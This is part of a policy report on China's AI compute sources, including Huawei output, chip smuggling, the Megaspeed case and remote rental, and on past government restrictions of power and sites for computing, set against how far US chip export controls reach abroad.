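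| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |

Legal imports were chips that the rules still allowed when they were sold. The other 84% came from sources that could replace the chips Washington refused to license. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much compute Chinese AI models would need, also came to about 2.8 million. The match is reassuring, but ChinaTalk claims accuracy only to within an order of magnitude and is least confident in its figures for remote access and smuggling.

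China's estimated total compute is small by American standards. A Blackwell accelerator provides about 2.5 H100 equivalents (H100e), so a single 1 GW site with 376,000 of them would have 940,000 H100e, a third of ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China.

### Chinese accelerators

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, with computing power equivalent to 880,000 NVIDIA H100s. It expects NVIDIA to produce 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. The total computing power of Huawei's chips would be less than 4% of NVIDIA's, and would reach only 6% even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

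Other estimates for 2026 are similar or lower. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favors stricter export controls, put Chinese output at 1 to 2% of American production. According to Feith, that estimate compares the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of NVIDIA's advanced B300 chips in China with 6.89 million in the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei would make two million chips, more than Epoch AI expects, and still put its output at about 4% of NVIDIA's, measured in computing power.

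Sources disagree more about the performance of individual chips. Epoch AI rates the Ascend 950, Huawei's newest accelerator, at about half an H100. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places one version, the 950PR, between the H100 and the more powerful H200. But even if every Huawei chip were twice as fast as Epoch AI estimates, the company's total output of computing power would be below 8% of NVIDIA's.

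High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main limit on Huawei's production of AI accelerators. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls on them took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the supply to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's computing output could stay around 1% of NVIDIA's through 2028. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC, China's main chipmaker, has enough advanced capacity to meet large domestic demand for processors, but an accelerator also needs memory. Huawei has designed one accelerator, the 950PR, to use a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity.

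Software is a further obstacle. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei chips but went back to NVIDIA after Huawei's engineers couldn't complete a training run. According to Singh in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, DeepSeek now plans to train its next-generation V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950, with a target date of 2027. If it succeeds, other Chinese developers will have more reason to switch to Huawei chips.

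The United States cannot block Huawei's chip sales within China, but it and its allies can limit how many chips Huawei makes by restricting exports of memory and lithography machines. That influence will shrink as Chinese memory production grows. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100 chips a year, at least 13 times its 2026 output but less than a fifth of what NVIDIA may produce in 2028.

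### The scale of diversion

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of all the compute in China and about 70% of what a 1 GW Blackwell site would hold. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 falls within that range.

The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Indictments and news investigations covered almost 300,000 H100e. Assuming every allegation is true, the total would be 375,000 if investigators found 80% of the trade and 3 million if they found 10%. Epoch AI discounts the allegations for possible errors and combines them with evidence from sellers in China. The seller evidence gave a median of 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the cases of missing or diverted chips.

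Customs data provide a rough independent check for smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it, because countries often classify and value the same goods differently.

Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and buyers can't count on NVIDIA for repairs. So even when export controls fail to keep chips out, they make them more expensive and less reliable. The United States can also prosecute sellers and refuse to supply companies it suspects.

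### The Megaspeed case

The case with the most political effect is that of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that US authorities suspect of diverting NVIDIA chips to China. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs by November 2025, while NVIDIA's records of the company's sites accounted for about 86,000. Epoch AI treats the other 50,000, equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, as allegedly diverted. This unproven case makes up more than a third of the alleged total, though Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing.

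Megaspeed denies the allegations and says it takes its obligations under US law extremely seriously, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. A gap in an inventory does not prove smuggling, because some chips could have been in storage, in transit or at a site that the count missed.

The official response began in 2024, when the Commerce Department began investigating possible export violations. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that the department asked NVIDIA for sales records in May 2025. The next month, NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company's premises. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers shipped to Malaysia, and Malaysia is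 investigating Megaspeed's local unit. Malaysia's trade minister said on November 18 that he had not yet received evidence that data center tenants had re-exported chips in violation of US rules.

Critics in Washington asked why the Commerce Department had not put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which would have required a licence for sales to the company. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions to protect relations with China. On the same day, November 16, the department issued its rule on remote access. A government that suspects diversion may therefore hesitate to act for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

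### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia gets the newest hardware without importing it or finding power for it at home. This was generally legal before November 2026, and the deals could be large. Tencent, for example, agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

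Singh reports that the Institute for Progress estimated remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* gives the underlying amounts as 1 million of 4.6 million H100e in 2026 and 2.8 million of 8.8 million in 2027. The 2026 share works out to 22%, slightly less than a quarter. The institute made the forecast before the November rule and used it to argue for tighter controls.

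ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the November 2026 share at about a fifth. Among clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, it estimates that rented chips make up a third, or about 1.2 million H100e. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that about 9 million H100e were commercially available to rent worldwide, which is a very loose upper limit.

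Most of the rented computing capacity that outsiders can observe is in a few places. ChinaTalk calculates that three sites in Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore, have 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Smaller rentals from ordinary cloud companies are much harder to find.

Under the November rule, existing providers have 90 days to obtain licences if they give Chinese companies more than a small cluster's worth of compute. If a provider in Johor doesn't comply, the United States can refuse to let it buy the next generation of chips. Cloud companies have good reason to take that threat seriously, because their chips go out of date in a few years. ChinaTalk estimates that for every 10 percentage points of China's rented compute the rule stops, the country's advanced computing capacity would be delayed by a little more than a month by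 the end of 2028. On that estimate, stopping half would cause a delay of more than five months.

The rule has important gaps. It exempts compute used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose which videos an app shows, and BIS must decide how to interpret and verify that exemption. As ChinaTalk reads it, the rule also doesn't cover data centers in the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia. Enforcement also depends on politics. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and ChinaTalk reports that a week after the rule came out, Trump pressed the board to reinstate him.

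The rule shows early signs of having an effect. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, from Tom's Hardware, cites a Reuters report that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI had postponed model releases because it had less access to advanced accelerators, and a Bloomberg report of spare computing capacity in the region. But Zhipu's delay could have other causes, and the spare capacity may go to customers elsewhere, so a few weeks of evidence isn't enough to show how much compute the rule has taken away.

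### Trading power for chips

The earlier formula for running accelerators can be extended to include their performance:

available compute = the smaller of (number of chips × performance per chip) and (power × performance per watt)

A country with plenty of electricity can accept poor performance per watt and make up for weak chips by using more of them. A developer with a small grid connection can do the reverse by buying more efficient chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is an example of the former approach. It links 384 Ascend 910C accelerators into one system, while NVIDIA's Blackwell rack links 72. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared the two in 2025, including the power for networking equipment:

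| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | NVIDIA Blackwell rack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Peak 16-bit speed, in petaflops (quadrillion operations per second) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW | 3.9 |
| Power per petaflop | 1.86 kW | 0.81 kW | 2.3 |

Huawei's system is faster than NVIDIA's, but it needs 2.3 times as much power for the same amount of computation. To match a 1 GW NVIDIA Blackwell site, a Huawei site would need 2.3 GW. At $60 per MWh, the extra 1.3 GW would cost about $0.7 billion a year, or 14% of what the NVIDIA site costs to own and run.

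Peak speed somewhat overstates the performance of Huawei's chips, because their less mature software leaves more of their capacity unused. The hardware also costs much more than the power. By Epoch AI's rough price estimates, NVIDIA's B300 offers 3.4 times as much low-precision computation per dollar as Huawei's Ascend 950DT. But the two chips offer about the same memory speed per dollar, and memory speed often limits how fast a finished model can answer users.

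China's local governments have made this trade cheaper. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were offering subsidies that cut power bills by up to half for large data centers using Chinese chips. Data centers with NVIDIA chips did not qualify. Chinese chips reportedly used 30 to 50% more electricity than NVIDIA's H20 to produce the same AI output. With the full subsidy, an operator using 50% more electricity would pay 25% less for power than one using H20s at full price (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75). Compared with Blackwell, the operator would use 2.3 times the electricity and pay 15% more, even at half the price.

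The subsidies make weak chips more attractive to use but don't increase their supply. Huawei's estimated 2026 output, 880,000 H100e, would provide slightly less compute than one 1 GW Blackwell site. At the CloudMatrix's efficiency, those chips would need about 2.2 GW. A single computing park in Inner Mongolia has a planned capacity of 2 GW, according to Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. China can therefore power far more Chinese accelerators than it can make, and another gigawatt of cheap electricity adds little compute until Huawei gets more memory.

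Older NVIDIA chips would relieve that shortage. The Institute for Progress estimated that with access to H200s, Chinese developers could match the performance of top American AI supercomputers at roughly 50% higher cost. *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* similarly concludes that American data centers are much more cost-efficient, but that unrestricted H200 sales would make the race in raw performance extremely close. If China lets its companies import older chips, then allowing their sale gives up much of the leverage gained by withholding newer ones.

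American developers can buy the newest chips but often can't get power quickly. NVIDIA claims that its Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell. If that is right, a developer with a 100 MW connection could replace its Blackwell chips with Rubin and do work that would have needed 540 MW on Blackwell. Restricting grid connections would therefore raise demand for efficient chips.

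### Better algorithms

Developers can also replace chips and power with better methods. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate:

compute needed after *t* months = compute needed now ÷ 2^(*t*/8)

After two years, a developer would need about an eighth as much compute for the same result, with an estimated range of a third to a twenty-eighth. Training that now takes a 1 GW site with 376,000 Blackwell accelerators would take 125 MW and 47,000 accelerators. Controls on electricity and on chips would weaken by the same factor, because a developer could achieve more with each megawatt and each accelerator. A developer could eventually use a small data center below a regulator's threshold, or a modest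 number of smuggled chips, to train a model that once required one of the world's largest sites.

Limited access to chips may encourage such savings. Chan testified to the US House committee on China that limited compute is one reason Chinese companies concentrate on efficient models. But their American competitors can use many of the same methods, especially once a Chinese company publishes them. Similarly, Epoch AI argues that methods that need less memory bandwidth would help NVIDIA as well as Huawei.

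Algorithms alone probably don't explain how close Chinese models are to American ones. The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, but the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight months, making up a sixteenfold disadvantage would take 32 months. The comparison is crude, since neither country uses all its compute to train one model. The Institute for Progress attributes much of the closeness to *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation replaces some of the compute the stronger model needed, but it works only while developers can get those outputs. Tom's Hardware reports that the gap could widen to nine months as American companies protect their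 models better and rented chips become scarcer.

Greater efficiency needn't reduce the total demand for chips and electricity, because cheaper AI attracts more use. If the compute needed for each task falls by a factor of *g*, and the number of tasks grows by *g*^*e*, then:

total compute after the improvement = total compute before × *g*^(*e* − 1)

The exponent *e* measures how strongly users respond to lower costs. After an eightfold improvement, total compute falls to about 35% of its previous level if *e* is 0.5, stays the same if *e* is 1, and rises to 2.8 times its previous level if *e* is 1.5.

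Recent growth in China suggests that demand for AI rises strongly when prices fall. Global Times reported a projection by the research company IDC and the server maker Inspur that the country's AI computing capacity would grow 87.9% in 2026. An analyst quoted in the article said that competition led by Chinese models had cut the price of using AI through online services by about 90% worldwide. Inspur and Global Times, which is state media, both have reasons to present growth favorably. New applications would also have raised demand even if prices had stayed constant. But shortages at individual companies fit the same pattern. Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* reports that Moonshot, a Chinese developer with a popular model, nearly ran out of server capacity and had to stop accepting new subscribers while it added servers.

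## What happened when governments restricted power or sites for computing

When a government restricts power in one place, developers can look for it elsewhere. Several governments have cut electricity to computing facilities or denied them sites, usually to protect a strained grid. The best-measured cases involve Bitcoin mining, in which specialized computers race to solve a numerical puzzle and the winner earns new coins. Analysts measure mining by its *hashrate*, the number of guesses the machines make each second. The unit is exahashes per second (EH/s), and one exahash is a billion billion guesses.

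### China's 2021 ban on mining

Inner Mongolia acted before the national government. It shut its cryptocurrency mines by April 2021 to meet energy targets, according to China Daily's *Inner Mongolia shutters cryptocurrency mining operations* (2021). In June, Sichuan ordered 26 mines to close and reportedly told power companies to cut off electricity to all mines in the province within days. A former miner said in Hong Kong Free Press' *Bitcoin dives as China widens crackdown on crypto mining* (2021) that inspectors made sure owners had removed their machines. China's central bank told banks to stop handling cryptocurrency transactions.

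A Chinese government notice in September 2021 banned new cryptocurrency mines and forbade power generators to supply miners. Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021) reports that the government also told officials to distinguish mining from cloud computing and other digital industries. Its reasons for the restrictions were financial risk, energy use and carbon emissions.

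China's mining ban had a large immediate effect. Worldwide hashrate fell 38% in June, roughly matching China's share before the crackdown (Rauchs 2021, *Geographic shift*). Reported mining in China dropped to zero in July and August. But China used inspectors, banks and power companies together, so we can't tell from this episode what a power cut alone would have achieved.

Reported mining in China jumped from zero back to 30.47 EH/s in September 2021, or 22% of the world total, and was still at 21% in January 2022, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). The Cambridge researchers doubt that anyone could have rebuilt so much capacity in a month, and think many miners had kept running and hidden their locations. If so, the reported zero was wrong, and part of the mining that appeared to have moved abroad that summer had never left China.

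The location data have other weaknesses. They come from the internet addresses of miners in a few pools, which are groups that combine their computing power and share the earnings. According to the Cambridge map's methodology, the sample covered only 32 to 38% of world hashrate, and pools once headquartered in China dominated it. Ireland and Germany together appeared to have 9% of world mining in August 2021, although the researchers knew of no significant mines in either country.

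China still had about 12% of world hashrate in mid-2026, behind only the United States and Russia, according to *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026). Philpot works for a company that sells services to miners, and its estimates aren't directly comparable with Cambridge's. Even so, China has one of the world's most capable enforcement systems, and five years after the ban it apparently hadn't removed a large, electricity-intensive industry from its territory.

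### Where the mining went

Rauchs (2021) reported in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* that China's share of bitcoin mining had been falling well before the ban, from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021. Miners were also used to moving. In 2020, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15% to 61% as the rainy season made hydropower cheap, while Xinjiang's fell from 55% to 10%.

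The United States and Kazakhstan appeared to gain most from the ban, but changes in share exaggerate the movement. When China's 46% disappears from the total, every other country's share rises even if it adds no machines:

share if only China stops = old share ÷ (1 − 0.46)

| Country | April 2021 | August 2021, if only China had stopped | August 2021, reported | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
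| China | 46% | 0% | 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 16.8% | 31.1% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 15.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 12.6% | 11.2% | 4.7% |

This arithmetic accounted for about three quarters of the rise in the American share between April and August, and for 70% of the rise in Kazakhstan's. Russia's share rose by less than the arithmetic alone would have produced.

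Absolute hashrate is a better guide. American mining grew from 15.74 EH/s in January 2021 to 26.18 in June, then to 70.97 in January 2022. If it had kept growing at the same percentage rate as in the first half of 2021, it would have reached about 53 EH/s. The remaining 18 EH/s, about two fifths of the increase after June, is a rough estimate of what the ban added. The estimate could be too low because some Chinese miners left before June, or too high because cheap power, available buildings and friendly state laws were drawing miners to the United States anyway.

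China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining reduced mining worldwide for only about six months. Hashrate hit a low of 57 EH/s on June 27, 2021, had nearly regained its earlier level by late December, and set a record of 248 EH/s in February 2022. Some of that growth came from new machines that their owners might otherwise have installed in China.

Bitcoin's design helped the recovery because the network pays out a roughly fixed number of coins each day, however much computing miners do. When a ban in one country shuts down machines, miners elsewhere therefore earn more coins. After hashrate fell 38% and the network adjusted the puzzle's difficulty, each remaining machine earned about 1.6 times as many coins as before (1 ÷ 0.62).

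### Kazakhstan cuts off the newcomers

Kazakhstan had cheap coal power and a border with China. Its hashrate peaked at 27.31 EH/s in October 2021, when its grid was already under strain. The energy ministry told The Diplomat (2021) that electricity consumption had risen 8% and that cryptocurrency miners accounted for most of the increase. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan (2022) put growth for all of 2021 at 6.1% nationally and 12% in the south, compared with about 2% in a normal year.

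The grid operator, KEGOC, blamed the shortage on both mining demand of more than 1,000 MW and more frequent breakdowns at power plants, according to Forkast. Failures at three plants had removed more than 1,000 MW of supply, about as much as the miners were using.

KEGOC began by rationing power to Kazakhstan's 50 registered miners, which used about 600 MW, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Cryptocurrency miners fled China for Kazakhstan, now they're causing power shortages* (2021). If KEGOC's figure for total mining was right, unregistered miners were using at least another 400 MW. The government could control the companies that had followed its rules much more easily than the ones that hadn't. In November, the mining company Xive announced that it was moving a mine out of the south because of the shortages (McGregor, *Kazakhstan welcomed the Bitcoin miners that China banned*, 2021).

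Kazakhstan's power operator, KEGOC, cut cryptocurrency miners off completely from January 24 to 31, 2022, according to Bloomberg's *Kazakhstan Unplugged Bitcoin Miners Before Blackout Hit Region*. On January 25, a blackout left southern Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan without power for about twelve hours, according to *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan*. Neftegaz.RU's *Kazakhstan power operator cuts crypto miners off the grid* quoted the head of the miners' association, who said KEGOC had already stopped supplying miners on January 17, giving them "an alibi." He had an obvious interest in clearing his members, but the timing suggests that registered miners didn't cause the blackout.

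The cut may not have reached every miner. If all of them had run at October's level until the 24th and then stopped, the January average would have been about 20 EH/s (27.31 × 23 ÷ 31). Cambridge reported 24.79 EH/s, even though a week-long internet shutdown also interrupted mining that month. Growth in November and December could explain part of the difference, and so could unregistered mines that kept running.

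Kazakhstan did lose mining in the longer run. Philpot puts the country's mining at about 15 EH/s in mid-2026, less than 2% of the world total, after years of electricity rationing, rules on selling coins and raids on illegal operators. Kazakhstan has since approved tax exemptions and provisions for gas-powered mining, which could bring some of the lost activity back.

### Québec's rate for blockchain computing

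Québec has gone furthest in regulating electricity according to what computers use it for. Its public utility, Hydro-Québec, had cheap hydropower and faced a rush of applications from cryptocurrency miners. A spokesman told The Narwhal that the miners would quickly have used up the utility's spare capacity and raised rates for everyone.

In 2018 the province's energy regulator approved a separate electricity rate and conditions for "cryptographic use applied to blockchains," which covers computers dedicated to calculations such as validating Bitcoin transactions. According to Langlois' *Cryptocurrency Mining*, the rules also applied to municipal utilities, so miners couldn't avoid them by buying power there, except for some capacity that was already under contract or available.

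The rate, now called Rate CB, applies from 50 kW of installed capacity, a thousandth of the 50 MW at which New York's moratorium starts. A new project of that size needs the provincial government's authorization. The customer must declare its blockchain use and stay within an authorized amount. Hydro-Québec charges more for electricity used above that amount or used to mine without permission.

Hydro-Québec can also order Rate CB customers to curtail their use on two hours' notice for up to 300 hours a year, according to the utility's *Québec’s blockchain industry*. The tariff has required customers to cut demand to 5% of their recent peak, although the utility's current summary says only that they must stay within their authorized demand. At 5%, a 100 MW mine would have to cut 95 MW. Over 300 hours, that would total 28,500 MWh, or about 3% of its annual use, mainly when the grid most needed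 the power.

Québec also rationed new supply. Hydro-Québec stopped issuing permits for new mines in 2018, and a formal moratorium followed in 2023, according to The Logic. The Narwhal expected miners to look to other provinces. There is little evidence of where they went, but Canadian hashrate grew only 5% between August 2021 and January 2022, while American hashrate grew 66%. This is consistent with the restriction having limited mining in Québec, although the figures cover all of Canada and American states were trying to attract miners at the time.

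Could a utility do the same for AI? Bitcoin machines are easy to classify because they do almost nothing else. An accelerator can train a language model, run a finished one or forecast the weather, so a declaration of "AI training" would need the kind of electrical monitoring that researchers have so far tested only in laboratories and simulations. A higher price for misdeclared use would also deter an AI company less. Electricity makes up over 80% of miners' cash operating costs, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report*, whereas at the 1 GW AI site it was about a tenth of total annual cost. (The second figure includes hardware, so the gap on a like-for-like basis is smaller.)

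AI developers could probably accept Québec's curtailment terms. At revenue of $10 to 12 billion a year per gigawatt, cutting a 1 GW site to 5% of its load for 300 hours would cost $325 million to $390 million. A developer who could open a year earlier by accepting those terms would earn far more than it lost. In February 2026, Hydro-Québec also proposed a separate rate for large data centers to make them cover the costs of their high demand (*A new rate for data centres and a rate adjustment for blockchains*, 2026).

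### Singapore's pause and Johor's growth

Singapore restricted ordinary data centers, which resemble AI sites much more than Bitcoin mines do. The government paused approvals for new ones from 2019 to January 2022 because data centers were taking a growing share of the small island's land and electricity, including about 7% of its power by 2020. The pause held because the state controls most of the land and a large building can't open there unnoticed. Existing data centers kept running, and projects already approved could still open.

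When the pause ended, Singapore made data center operators compete for new capacity. For a pilot round in 2022, the government published criteria that included high energy efficiency and a contribution to the country's economy, and in 2023 it chose four proposals totaling about 80 MW. A second round opened in December 2025 with at least 200 MW on offer and a requirement for greener power. Singapore has shown that a government with scarce sites can choose among operators on grounds other than price, though it has not used this power to impose safety rules on AI models.

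Meanwhile, the Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait from Singapore, became one of Asia's fastest-growing data center markets. It had roughly 10 MW of capacity in 2021. By 2024, industry counts that included projects under construction and in planning exceeded 1 GW.

People often credit Singapore's pause for this boom, and it surely helped. Companies that wanted to serve Singapore needed somewhere close, and many of Johor's first large projects date from the pause. But Johor also had cheap land, available power and a welcoming government, and it grew fastest after the pause ended, when demand for AI computing took off.

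Much of Johor's growth would likely have happened without Singapore's pause. Singapore had about 1,000 MW of data center capacity at the time. Assuming it would otherwise have grown by 15% a year, three years without new approvals displaced roughly 520 MW (1,000 × 1.15³ − 1,000). Even if all of that had gone to Johor, it would account for only about half of a 1 GW pipeline. This estimate excludes the additional projects that Singapore's tight limits after 2022 probably sent across the border.

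Singapore lost influence over any computing that moved to Johor. It can set efficiency standards for buildings on its own territory, but Malaysia sets the rules in Johor. Johor has since become more selective too. A state committee set up in 2024 rejected almost 30% of applications in its first months, and the national government is now planning its disclosure law.

### Ireland's limits around Dublin

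Dublin is one of Europe's largest data center hubs, and its grid ran short of capacity as the industry grew. Around 2021, EirGrid, the national transmission grid operator, in effect stopped offering new data center connections in the Dublin area and indicated that this could last until 2028. In November 2021 the energy regulator told grid companies to judge applications by location, whether the applicant could supply its own power or storage, and whether it could reduce demand when asked.

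The limits had little short-run effect on data centers' total electricity use. Data centers used 14% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2021 and 22% in 2024, according to the country's Central Statistics Office. Their share grew because companies kept filling sites that already had connection agreements. Some Irish developers also sought connections to the gas network to generate their own power.

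It is unclear where the refused projects went. Data center construction grew in many European cities in those years, but the same companies were expanding almost everywhere, and there is no public record of the projects they abandoned in Ireland. The Irish case is therefore good evidence that a connection limit can stop new applicants, but only weak evidence about whether their projects moved elsewhere.

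In December 2025 the regulator replaced the near-freeze with conditions. A new data center must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that can match its demand. Within several years, it must also cover 80% of its annual use with new Irish renewable power. These conditions help the grid but make cutting off grid power a less effective way to shut a data center down.

### How much of this applies to AI

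AI computing would probably move more slowly than Bitcoin mining. A mining machine needs only power, cooling and a modest internet connection, so an owner can unplug thousands of them and restart them in another country within weeks. A frontier AI site takes years to build. Its owner could ship the accelerators elsewhere, but the buildings and electrical works would stay behind, and the accelerators would lose value before a new site was ready. When some Bitcoin miners shut down, the remaining miners also automatically share the same fixed daily payout. AI companies have no equivalent, although a shutdown would raise the price of computing elsewhere.

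An AI company that has already built its site is therefore easier to hold to conditions than a miner is. Before it builds, it has less to lose and can still choose another state or country. The Singapore case suggests that new investment can go elsewhere even when existing buildings remain.

Distance does little to stop AI computing from moving abroad. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so using a data center 10,000 kilometers away adds about a tenth of a second to each exchange. That delay hardly matters for a chatbot that takes several seconds to answer. It matters even less for training, which needs fast connections within the data center but not to customers. Some work must stay close, such as running trading systems that need extremely fast responses or processing records that must by law remain in the country.

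Sites built to power Bitcoin mining can also be reused for AI. Publicly listed Bitcoin miners have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and similar computing, according to Philpot, and some are replacing their mining machines with GPUs. A rule that covers only new grid connections could miss such a conversion, because the site's power supply may not change.

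## Whether the energy lever stops at the border

Computing that leaves one country often reappears in another, as some of it did after China banned Bitcoin mining and Singapore paused data center approvals. The first government then has no say over how the new site runs. On this view, the energy lever works only at home and the chip lever works abroad. The argument has five steps:

1. Electricity is under the control of the government where the data center stands.
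2. A developer that can't build in one country can build in another.
3. No government controls the supply of electricity worldwide.
4. Chip controls follow the product after it leaves the exporting country.
5. Only chip controls, therefore, can influence foreign developers.

Control over electricity is mostly local, with a few exceptions. Singapore generates about 95% of its electricity from imported natural gas, so its gas suppliers could pressure its government, though cutting supply would hit homes and hospitals as well as data centers. A government can also regulate its own companies' sites abroad. President Trump has talked about restricting American companies' overseas data centers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), but it is unclear whether a policy will follow.

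Moving a large AI site to another country takes years, and the new site needs chips as well as power. If Texas turned down an American developer, the developer could build in Malaysia only as long as the US government let it export accelerators there. How easily a developer can escape an energy restriction therefore depends partly on export law.

The conclusion also conflates foreign developers with foreign sites. A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia is a foreign developer using an American grid. ChinaTalk interprets the new US rule on remote access as not covering such rentals, so an energy restriction in Virginia could affect a company that the chip rule does not. The utility would still have trouble finding out which building the company was using.

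### How US law follows a chip abroad

A country can ordinarily regulate goods on its own territory and goods exported from it. The *foreign direct product rule* also applies US export law to certain goods that foreign companies make abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a version for advanced computing in October 2022 and extended its chip controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

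Suppose TSMC makes an NVIDIA accelerator in Taiwan, another company builds it into a server in Thailand, and a data center in Indonesia buys the server. Nothing in this chain passes through the United States. The rule applies to it in steps:

- **Product.** The item has to be on the list of advanced chips, computers that contain them, and related goods.
- **Origin.** The maker must have used certain American technology or software directly, or a plant whose major equipment is itself a product of such technology. Nearly all leading-edge chips qualify, because designers use American software and factories use American machines.
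- **Destination.** Some versions of the rule cover only shipments to particular countries or companies. The version for AI chips applies worldwide, and BIS kept that scope in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).
- **Licence.** A chip that meets these tests is subject to US law, but that alone doesn't block the sale. The seller still has to check whether this buyer, country and use require a licence.

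A foreign-made chip covered by export controls stays covered after a foreign company builds it into a board or server (National Law Review, 2026).

This rule has no equivalent for electricity. An American turbine may be subject to export law, but the power it generates isn't, and power from many plants mixes on the grid before it reaches a data center. American law can still apply to an accelerator as it moves from Taiwan to Thailand to Indonesia because the accelerator remains a separate object with a serial number.

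In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend accelerators anywhere in the world risked breaking US export rules, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology. Washington cannot enforce those rules against Ascend users inside China. In a third country it can threaten to cut off the user's supply of American chips, but that threat means little to a company that has already switched to Huawei.

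### Why the chip lever still needs allies

TSMC and ASML obey American export rules mainly because they depend on American suppliers and customers. For instance, the light sources in ASML's EUV machines come from a subsidiary in San Diego. That dependence gives Washington a strong threat, but carrying it out would also damage the factories that make NVIDIA's chips.

Allied governments' own export controls make the threat less necessary. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. The Dutch government licensed one for a Chinese customer in 2018 but did not renew the licence when it lapsed the next year, Reuters reported in 2020. The Netherlands also controls exports of the more advanced of ASML's older machines, and Japan licenses exports of chipmaking equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) extended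 US controls over foreign-made chipmaking tools but exempted shipments from both countries. Washington chose to rely on their laws instead of applying its own over their objections.

The United States also needs allies to find out what happens to chips after they are sold. BIS has only a small number of officers abroad, and they generally need the local government's consent to inspect a site. Taiwanese or Malaysian customs officers can stop a shipment at the port, while an American official usually learns about the shipment from records.

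The November 2026 rule puts some strain on these relationships. It requires a licence when a factory makes certain advanced chips for a designer that BIS has neither approved nor authorized, wherever the chips are going. Designers headquartered in Israel can't qualify as authorized, so those that hadn't already been approved face immediate disruption, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The US rule can therefore make it hard for an Israeli company to have its own design made in Taiwan.

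Chip controls follow the product abroad. The United States can write the rule alone, but it needs cooperation from the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and the countries that host data centers to keep it effective for long.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies had been renting chips abroad that they couldn't import, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) blocks much of that access. It is an interim final rule, so it has legal force while the bureau is still collecting comments on it.

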